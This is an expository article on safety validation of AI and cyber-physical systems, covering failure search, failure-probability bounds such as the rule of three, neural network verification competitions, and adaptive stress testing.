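# Searching for an AI system's most likely failures instead of proving it has none

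## Four questions about failure, and what a clean test record answers

Safety validation means finding out, before a system goes into service, whether it can fail, how, and how often. Engineers developed much of it for machines whose failures can kill people, such as aircraft and self-driving cars. Researchers have since applied the same methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A system's makers can try to prove that it never fails, search for its most likely failures, or estimate how often it will fail. People easily confuse the kinds of evidence these efforts produce, because any of them can end without finding a failure.

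### System, specification and reference distribution

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a system operating in an environment that acts on it through disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a noisy sensor reading or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Here x stands for one complete sequence of disturbances, from the start of a run to its end. If the system and the environment stay the same, x determines everything that happens, so each x either leads to a failure or does not.

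What counts as a failure depends on the specification, a statement precise enough for a computer to check. In one of the survey's aviation examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Writing a specification is harder for language models because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance, so researchers use a judge to label each output as harmful or harmless. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), the judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any failure probability from such a test is the probability that the judge labels an output harmful, so it is affected by the judge's mistakes.

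The last ingredient is the reference distribution, which assigns a probability p(x) to every x. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or from data on the real environment. Without one, "likely" and "how often" have no meaning. An autopilot has one failure probability in calm air and another in thunderstorms, and both numbers can be correct. A language model's failure probability also depends on the distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests models on problems such as mathematical reasoning tasks, which it generates by filling templates with values drawn uniformly from a fixed range. The failure probability it estimates applies to that mix of problems, and a user who asks a different mix will see a different rate.

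### One toy system, four answers

With these pieces in place, it is possible to ask four separate things about a system.

- Does a failure exist? Engineers call the search for one *falsification*. Any x that violates the specification will do, however improbable.
- Which failure is most likely? The answer is the failing x with the largest p(x).
- How probable is failure in total? The answer is the sum of p(x) over every failing x, the failure probability.
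- Can anyone rule failure out? *Verification* is the attempt to prove that no x in a stated set violates the specification.

Suppose a toy system can fail along 2,001 paths. One path has a probability of 1 in a million, and each of the other 2,000 has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

Falsification succeeds as soon as it finds any of the 2,001 failure paths. If a tester runs the system under its reference distribution, the first failure arrives after about 48,000 runs on average, and 20 times out of 21 it will be one of the minor paths. A search for the most likely failure returns the main path, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The 2,000 minor paths together have a probability of 2 in 100,000, so the total failure probability is 2.1 in 100,000. An engineer who mistook the main path's probability for the total would underestimate the risk by a factor of 21, and one who repaired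 only that path would reduce the total from 2.1 to 2.0 in 100,000. Verification over all possible x cannot succeed, because the failure paths are counterexamples.

The toy's proportions are a choice. In another system, a single path might carry nearly all the risk, and repairing it would be most of the job. But you can't tell these cases apart by looking at the most likely failure alone. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes a related criticism of falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends estimating the total failure probability in any case, because doing so produces a collection of failures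 from which the most likely is easy to pick out.

That seems right as long as the collection is complete. If the estimation misses a failure mode, meaning a way the system can fail, the total will be too low and the failure identified as most likely may be the wrong one. Finding the single most likely failure is also useful in itself, because an engineer can replay it, see what went wrong and fix it, which a total of 2.1 in 100,000 alone doesn't allow. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation, looks for the most likely failure for this reason.

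### What kind of bound each answer gives

If a tester finds a failure x and knows its probability p(x), the system's failure probability is at least p(x). Each further distinct failure adds its own probability to this lower bound. In the toy system, finding the main path establishes a risk of at least 1 in a million, and finding 500 of the minor paths as well raises the bound to 6 in a million. The bound can't fall as the search continues, and it holds even if the search was unsystematic.

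In physical systems, however, quantities such as wind speed vary continuously, so any exact sequence of gusts has probability zero, and p(x) is a density rather than a probability. A nonzero lower bound on the failure probability therefore requires a whole region of failing sequences around the one the search found. Language models don't have this problem, because their outputs consist of discrete tokens and the model computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the exact probability of a complete output. Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful outputs they find for a prompt, and the sum is a lower bound on how often the model will answer that prompt harmfully.

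A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The lower bound on the failure probability stays at zero, and the search sets no upper bound because it may have looked in the wrong places. Yet Corso and colleagues count a system as safe either when "adequate exploration" has found no failure or when its failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on testing ships' control systems, uses nearly the same two criteria, though it acknowledges that falsification provides no formal proof of correctness. The exploration criterion is much weaker than the probability criterion because it depends on what counts as "adequate", which a search that finds nothing does not by itself quantify.

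If a proof shows that a system never fails on a certain set of inputs, the system's overall failure probability can be no higher than the probability of an input falling outside that set. This can be a weak guarantee. In the toy system, someone could choose a set that excludes all 2,001 failing paths and correctly prove that the system never fails within it, but the system would still fail 2.1 times in 100,000. The limit also holds only if the proof's mathematical model matches the real machine and the specification captures the harm that people care about.

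Between floor and ceiling lies the estimate, which comes with a margin of error and can miss in either direction.

### Direct sampling

The simplest way to get an estimate is direct sampling. The tester draws n cases from the reference distribution, counts the k that fail, and reports k/n. This requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, and the estimate is correct on average.

It is also slow when failures are rare. Ten thousand runs of the toy system would produce a clean record 81% of the time, and a hundred thousand runs would still do so about one time in eight. To reduce the estimate's typical error to a tenth of the true value, the tester has to see about 100 failures, which for the toy system means nearly five million runs.

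The usual way to express the uncertainty is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If a test yields k failures, the interval's upper limit is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the probability at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the whole test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure probability. Suppose that 100,000 runs of the toy system yield two failures. The estimate is 2 in 100,000, very close to the true value, but the interval extends from about 0.24 to 7.2 in 100,000, a thirtyfold range.

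When the tester sees no failures at all, the lower limit is zero and only the upper one matters. It has a simple form. If the true failure probability is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has sunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

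p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain injury has shown, at 95% confidence, only that its rate is no higher than about 3%. The Clopper-Pearson formula that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models gives a slightly higher limit for a clean record, about 3.7/n, because it is two-sided and allots half of the 5% chance of error to a lower limit that is zero anyway.

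One of their experiments shows how far apart the lower and upper limits can be. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a prompt asking for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, direct sampling produced no harmful answer. The upper limit on the probability of one was 5.2%, the formula's result for about 69 clean answers. A guided search with the same budget found harmful answers whose probabilities added up to about 4 in 10 million, which is the lower limit. The true probability could lie anywhere between the two, a range of five orders of magnitude.

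The figure 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds adopted out of caution can backfire when people use them in further calculations. For example, suppose n trials show none of ten kinds of failure. Adding ten separate bounds of 3/n gives 30/n, although the same trials support a bound of 3/n on all ten together. Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. The estimate then depends considerably on the prior. The uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior are both common choices meant to express ignorance, but they give average estimates of about 1/n and 1/(2n), respectively, from the same clean record.

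### A billion queries a day

The rule of three makes it easy to calculate how many clean trials are needed to support a very low failure rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000, or 99.999% reliability ("five nines"), takes 300,000 clean trials. A rate of 1 in a billion takes three billion, and if one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion. At one test a second, three billion trials would take 95 years. Engineers have long known that testing cannot confirm some reliability targets.

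The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in a billion, it would get through three billion trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be nearly sixty times lower.

Even a failure rate of 1 in a billion can matter for a chatbot, because a service that answers a billion queries a day would then fail once a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a million queries a day and a failure rate of 1 in a million. The paper approximates the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day as 1, but the correct figure is about 63%, because some days have several failures and others have none.

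Real services are larger than this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Three billion trials would be about 27 hours of that traffic. The volume has probably grown since, as OpenAI had 700 million active users in July 2025 and reported more than a billion in 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Deployment therefore soon becomes a far bigger test than any the developer ran beforehand, and users are exposed to the failures it reveals.

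Developers test on far fewer queries before release, typically hundreds to thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A clean record on 1,000 queries is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would produce three million failures a day at a billion queries a day.

The figure of three million failures a day assumes that the test queries resemble the traffic. Safety tests usually consist of dangerous requests, which presumably make up a small part of what people ask. If one query in 10,000 were of the kind tested, and the rest never led to a failure, the same clean record would be consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The number depends on the reference distribution, so a developer who does not know how often dangerous requests arrive cannot turn a benchmark score into a daily count.

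Direct sampling cannot estimate a failure rate when failures are too rare to appear in the sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports results only for combinations of model and problem template that produced enough failures within its testing budget. Importance sampling is one attempt to get around this limit. It draws test cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

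### Which prompt arrives, and which output follows

For a language model, x consists of the prompt a user sends and the random draws by which the model picks its tokens. Because of these draws, the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. The failure probability of the whole service is then the average of the elicitation probabilities over all the prompts that users send.

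Most safety tests sample only one or a few outputs per prompt, so they can miss much of what the model might do. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get around the models' safety training. They first took a single answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

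These percentages are not failure rates, because a request that draws one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that draws 5,000. The judge also has 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request, so a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as unsafe even for a flawless model. Still, smaller experiments have also found rare harmful answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times from a small Gemma model and found harmful responses at every temperature it tried (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). Three or fewer samples were not enough to establish that a prompt was safe.

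*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much variation comes from the prompt and how much from random sampling, though for the quality of answers and not for failures. Nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. Differences between prompts accounted for 44% of the variance in quality, and differences between repeated answers by the same model to the same prompt accounted for 25%. Most of the rest came from particular models doing better on particular prompts. The split could be quite different for rare failures.

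The division determines how low a bound on the failure rate a clean record can support. Imagine two models that both fail once in a million queries. The first always responds harmfully to one prompt in a million and handles every other prompt perfectly. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. Now suppose a tester takes 1,000 prompts, samples each 1,000 times, and sees a million harmless outputs. If the tester knew that the model was of the second kind, these would count as a million independent trials, and the rule of three would give a bound of 3 in a million. For a model of the first kind, repeating a prompt adds no information, so the tester has only 1,000 trials and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

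Since nobody knows beforehand which kind of model is being tested, only the weaker bound is safe to state. A tester who can sample a million outputs and wants to bound the total failure probability does better to draw a million fresh prompts and sample each once. The bound is then 3 in a million for both models. Repeated sampling is useful instead for finding out which prompts are dangerous and how dangerous each one is.

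## How a worst-case proof is computed, and why none covers a deployed language model

More trials without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but never to zero. Verification tries to prove that no input in a stated set causes a failure, even if the set is infinite. For a neural network, a verifier does this by passing the whole set through the network at once and tracking how large or small each number inside could become.

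A verifier needs the network with all its weights, a set of inputs and a property of the output. The input set might be every image that differs from a certain photo by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property might be that the network still labels the image a stop sign. The verifier then proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

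Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU units (short for rectified linear unit). Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU units a and b, and one output y:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

y = a + b

Let the input set be all numbers x from −1 to 1. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to derive this from bounds.

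The simplest method, interval bound propagation, goes through the network layer by layer and records only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. −x lies in the same range as x, so b also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals puts y between 0 and 2.

If the property is y ≤ 3, the proof is finished. A few additions have covered infinitely many inputs.

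The property y ≤ 1.5 is true, but the bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. The intervals ignore that a and b both depend on x. For a to be 1, x must be 1, and for b to be 1, x must be −1, so a and b are never both 1.

The remedy is to split the input set. When x lies between 0 and 1, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x lies between −1 and 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves y ≤ 1.5. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, and trying x = 1 would produce a counterexample.

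This procedure, called *branch and bound*, computes bounds, splits the problem where they are inconclusive, and continues with only the unsettled pieces. A verifier can also split on a ReLU unit, treating the case where its sum is positive separately from the case where it isn't. Once the verifier has fixed the case for every unit, the network is a linear function, and its highest value is easy to compute exactly. But the number of cases doubles with each undecided unit, so 300 units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

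Much of a verifier's work therefore goes into tightening the bounds. Instead of two numbers per unit, it can keep two straight lines, one above the unit's output and one below it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years, combines such linear bounds with branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, includes each split in the bound calculation, and runs many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

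### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they cannot settle y ≤ 1.5. Branching on the ReLU units makes the method complete, because the number of cases is finite and the network is linear in each.

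Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can report a proof for a system that fails, while an incomplete one sometimes leaves its user without an answer. SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, spreads test points evenly over the input set, searches around the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones, and reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The extremes that a search finds always lie within the true range of outputs, so it can miss a violation, whereas bound propagation encloses the whole range.

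### What verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, gives the best overview of what these tools can do. In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote, and an extended track had nine more. According to Kaulen and colleagues' tables, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so a guess raised a tool's expected score only if it was more than 93.75% likely to be right.

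The 95% figure somewhat overstates the field's progress, because 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark of networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 92% of the rest. It solved 64.5% of the problems in a benchmark of photographs in 100 categories, though the people who set those problems had removed the easiest ones.

Networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor guide to difficulty. On the largest network, an image classifier, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems, some of which let only one pixel vary. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it solved 125 of 200. The proposers had filtered out easy cases here too, and the transformers' architecture is also harder to bound.

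The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems (94%) and gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks briefly for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching, still solved 46%.

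Counts of wrong answers are only lower bounds, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and notice a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample. The benchmark SoundnessBench tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false. α,β-CROWN found 50 counterexamples, but two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the properties respectively.

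Whether those 30 answers counted as errors depended on rounding. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, and the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they rechecked all counterexamples with a tolerance of one in a million, NeuralSAT's wrong answers across the main track rose from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20, and these increases of 12 and 18 account for the 30. So even a proof about a fully specified network depends on an assumption about the hardware that runs it.

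Most of these proofs are also local, meaning that each covers only inputs close to one particular input. Ladner and colleagues trained a network to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. When the researchers trained a network of the same type for changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%.

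A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all 6,604 small regions that the first network's proofs cover, so the proofs barely limit how likely the network is to fail in use. The 66.0% is an estimate, from direct sampling, of how often a proof will succeed on further images of the same kind. Guaranteeing a result for a new image requires running the verifier again on that image. This can be slow. Across six networks of this type, 5% of the attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

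### Why attention loosens the bounds

Transformers, the networks behind language models, combine information from different tokens through a mechanism named attention. It gives every token a score s, converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. The conversion is the softmax function:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so raising one lowers all the others. Bounding each weight separately loses this connection.

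Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 2, and the verifier has bounded each exponential between 1 and 3. Each weight then lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The lowest possible weighted average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, with as much weight as possible on the smaller value. A verifier that treated the weights as independent would let both be 1/4 at once and get a lower bound of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. The average can't be that low, because the weights must sum to 1. Actual verifiers use better approximations, but they also lose some precision at the softmax.

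Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to compute the exact minimum. They proved that it always occurs with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, and showed that only K + 1 of these need checking. The verifier sorts the tokens by value. Then, for each m from 0 to K, it gives the m tokens with the smallest values their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. In the two-token example, the three candidates have averages of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.5, so the minimum is 1.25.

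They tested the method on small transformers that classify handwritten digits, with each image cut into 16 patches that serve as tokens. At a perturbation of 0.02 per pixel, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. At 0.03 it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. On the much easier task of telling only zeros from ones, the certified share at 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8%.

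That is a large improvement for a single step of one architecture, but no method that knows only a separate interval for each score can do better. Further gains have to come from tracking how the scores move together, or from other parts of the network. Longer inputs also remain a problem. In a test on artificial attention problems, the new method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

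### From a digit classifier to a chatbot

A deployed language model is far larger than any network in these competitions. Even Llama 3.2 3B, the small model in the explosives test by Nazeri and colleagues, has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest VNN-COMP network, and a prompt can be thousands of tokens long. Faster hardware and better bounds might eventually overcome the problem of size, but size is not the only obstacle.

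Verification also has a theoretical limit. Unless P equals NP, no verifier can settle every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Edoardo Manino based a VNN-COMP benchmark on another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. Manino turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a ReLU network with one hidden layer of c + 2v units. The network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a complete verifier can also solve 3-SAT.

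The stronger claim that verification must take exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, or on a stronger version of it. That claim lost its support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis and therefore the stronger version too, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on either version. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically yield a fast verifier, because translating a large network into a 3-SAT formula produces a much larger problem.

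These statements are about the hardest instances. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The proofs apply to idealised transformers that accept text of any length. A real model has a maximum length, so in principle someone could run it on every possible prompt and compute the probability of every possible answer.

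In practice there are too many prompts to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only query a model must try every prompt in the worst case.

Bound propagation uses the network's internal computations, so it can cover infinitely many images without trying each one. But it needs an input set that it can enclose tightly, such as the images close to a given photograph, and the set of all possible text is very different. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. A box wide enough to contain every token's embedding at every position would consist almost entirely of points that correspond to no text, and bounds over it would probably be too loose to prove anything of interest.

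The benchmark that comes closest to chatbots, safeNLP, avoids this by verifying something much smaller. It supplied the 1,080 easy problems in the 2025 main track. Its networks are small classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. A successful proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produced the points, and it doesn't cover rewordings that land outside the box.

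Another approach is to replace the transformer with something simpler. Jiang and colleagues verify programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting symbols that researchers use as a stand-in for transformers. Agarwal and colleagues convert a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states. A proof about the stand-in applies to the transformer only to the extent that the two behave alike. C-RASP's standard examples are tasks such as recognising balanced brackets, which are very different from conversation.

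A proof also needs a mathematical statement of the property, and nobody has one for harm. In VNN-COMP, the property is a set of inequalities between numbers, such as one label scoring higher than another. A developer could define harm as whatever a judge model flags and try to prove that the judge never flags an answer, but a harmful answer that the judge fails to flag would satisfy that property. Harm also depends on things outside the text, since the same paragraph about a toxin can help a doctor or a poisoner.

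Even without these difficulties, the statement "this model cannot produce a harmful output" would be false for a chatbot that samples in the ordinary way. The model chooses each token using a softmax, which gives every possible token a probability above zero. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text that fits within the length limit has a positive probability after every prompt, and some of those texts are harmful. If a harmful answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of at least one in a million, the answer's probability could be as low as 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. No one needs to worry about an event that rare, but the statement says it is impossible.

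A useful proof would therefore establish an upper bound, for instance that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in a billion for every prompt in some set. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers a search has found, as Nazeri and colleagues do, gives only a lower bound. An upper bound also has to account for the answers nobody has examined.

The argument has exceptions. If a service always picks the most probable token, or samples only from the most probable few, many outputs become impossible. A filter on the output also blocks whatever it recognises, and very small probabilities can round to zero inside a computer. In these cases "never" might be true for some set of prompts, but proving it would still require overcoming all the other obstacles.

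### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects instead of its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), claiming that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

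Small versions of this already exist. One VNN-COMP benchmark has a neural network that flies a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The world model is a second, shallow network trained to imitate the drone's dynamics, and the specification is a mathematical condition for stable flight. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. It also settled 63 of 69 problems in another benchmark, which has a network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid and uses the power flow equations as the world model.

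The main objection is that a proof about a model may not hold for the real system. The 68 drone proofs are about a network that imitates a drone, so whether they hold for the drone itself depends on how good the imitation is. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that this gap between model and system is unavoidable because proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. He adds that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body, and that even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

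Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact. An engineer designs a bridge for a load heavier than any likely to occur, without predicting each gust of wind. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want world models that represent their own uncertainty. Developers could also restrict an AI system to tasks for which good models exist, or monitor it in operation and switch to a simpler backup system when events differ from the model's predictions.

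These replies seem convincing for a power grid, where the AI acts by setting a few physical quantities whose effects engineers understand well. They are much weaker for a chatbot, because its effects depend on what its readers decide to do, and a world model would have to include those people.

Suppose a certificate shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a billion if the world model is adequate, and suppose there is a 1% chance that it isn't. The best upper bound on the total probability of harm is then just over 1%. Tightening the certificate's bound to one in a trillion would barely lower this upper bound, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the world model. The certificate can't reduce that doubt, though tests and expert judgement can.

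### When AI writes the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of the proving. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine, so a small, trusted program can check proofs from an untrusted AI system. This part of their plan looks much more realistic than in 2023. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

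AI can also build verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. Users still have to trust its code. VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

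Better provers will not remove the complexity barrier, because some short proofs may not exist. A counterexample is just one input, but a proof that there are none may have to be extremely long. If the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof whose length grows only polynomially with the network's size. Developers may be able to avoid such cases by training networks to be easy to verify, though the CIFAR-10 results suggest that this would reduce accuracy.

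Proofs that are easy to produce should help most where people can already state what they want. The code that controls which files an AI agent may open is ordinary software, and "the agent never opens a file outside this folder" is a precise property of it. It is harder to state precisely what makes text harmful. If someone added a few lines of code to delete the three chemical names from the explosives test, an AI system could easily prove that a chatbot never prints them, but the chatbot could still give the whole recipe using other words for the same chemicals. AI can also help draft a better property, but people have to decide whether the draft covers what they mean by harm, which a proof checker cannot verify.

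## Adaptive stress testing: a search for the most likely failure

When a system is too complicated to verify, engineers can run it in a simulator and look for failures. But a search that accepts any failure tends to find useless ones. On a road, for example, a collision is almost always possible, because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to react. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method that searches for the most likely failure. It was developed to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers have since applied it to cars, ships, flight software and language models.

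### The reward

The simulator contains both the system and its environment, and it advances in steps. At each step t, a disturbance xₜ acts on the environment, for instance by making a pedestrian walk faster. The reference distribution gives the disturbance a probability p(xₜ | sₜ), which may depend on the current state sₜ of the simulation. A run of T steps then has the probability

P = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

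and the aim is to find the run with the largest P among those that end in failure. (For continuous disturbances P is a density, but the search works in the same way.)

An ordinary simulation draws the disturbances at random. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program called the agent chooses them. It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that find, by trial and error, the choices with the highest total reward. The agent receives

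- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance it chooses,
- a fixed bonus R if the run ends in failure,
- a penalty −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, such as the gap between car and pedestrian.

A run that ends in failure therefore earns

log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(x_T | s_T) + R = log P + R

because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. R is the same for every failure, and log P rises whenever P does, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. The logarithms are necessary because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the probability of a run is a product.

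This works only if the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart. Suppose that R is 0 and that the most likely collision has a log P of −40. An uneventful run in which the car passes the pedestrian at 3 metres might have a log P of −5, and subtracting the distance gives a total of −8. The uneventful run scores higher, so the agent would learn to avoid collisions. Subtracting a further 10,000 from every run without a failure solves the problem.

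The miss distance guides the search by distinguishing near misses from runs in which nothing happened. Once the agent has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely one, and the severity of the crash doesn't affect the reward.

### Two solvers and a partly closed box

Lee and colleagues' solver, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. Each run starts at the root and follows, at every fork, the branch with the highest value of

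Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward of earlier runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the fork and n the number of visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much. When the run leaves the known tree, the solver adds a new fork and picks the remaining disturbances at random. It then updates the averages along the path. Since there are endless possible disturbances, the solver also limits how fast a fork can grow new branches. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, a fork has about 177 branches after 1,000 visits.

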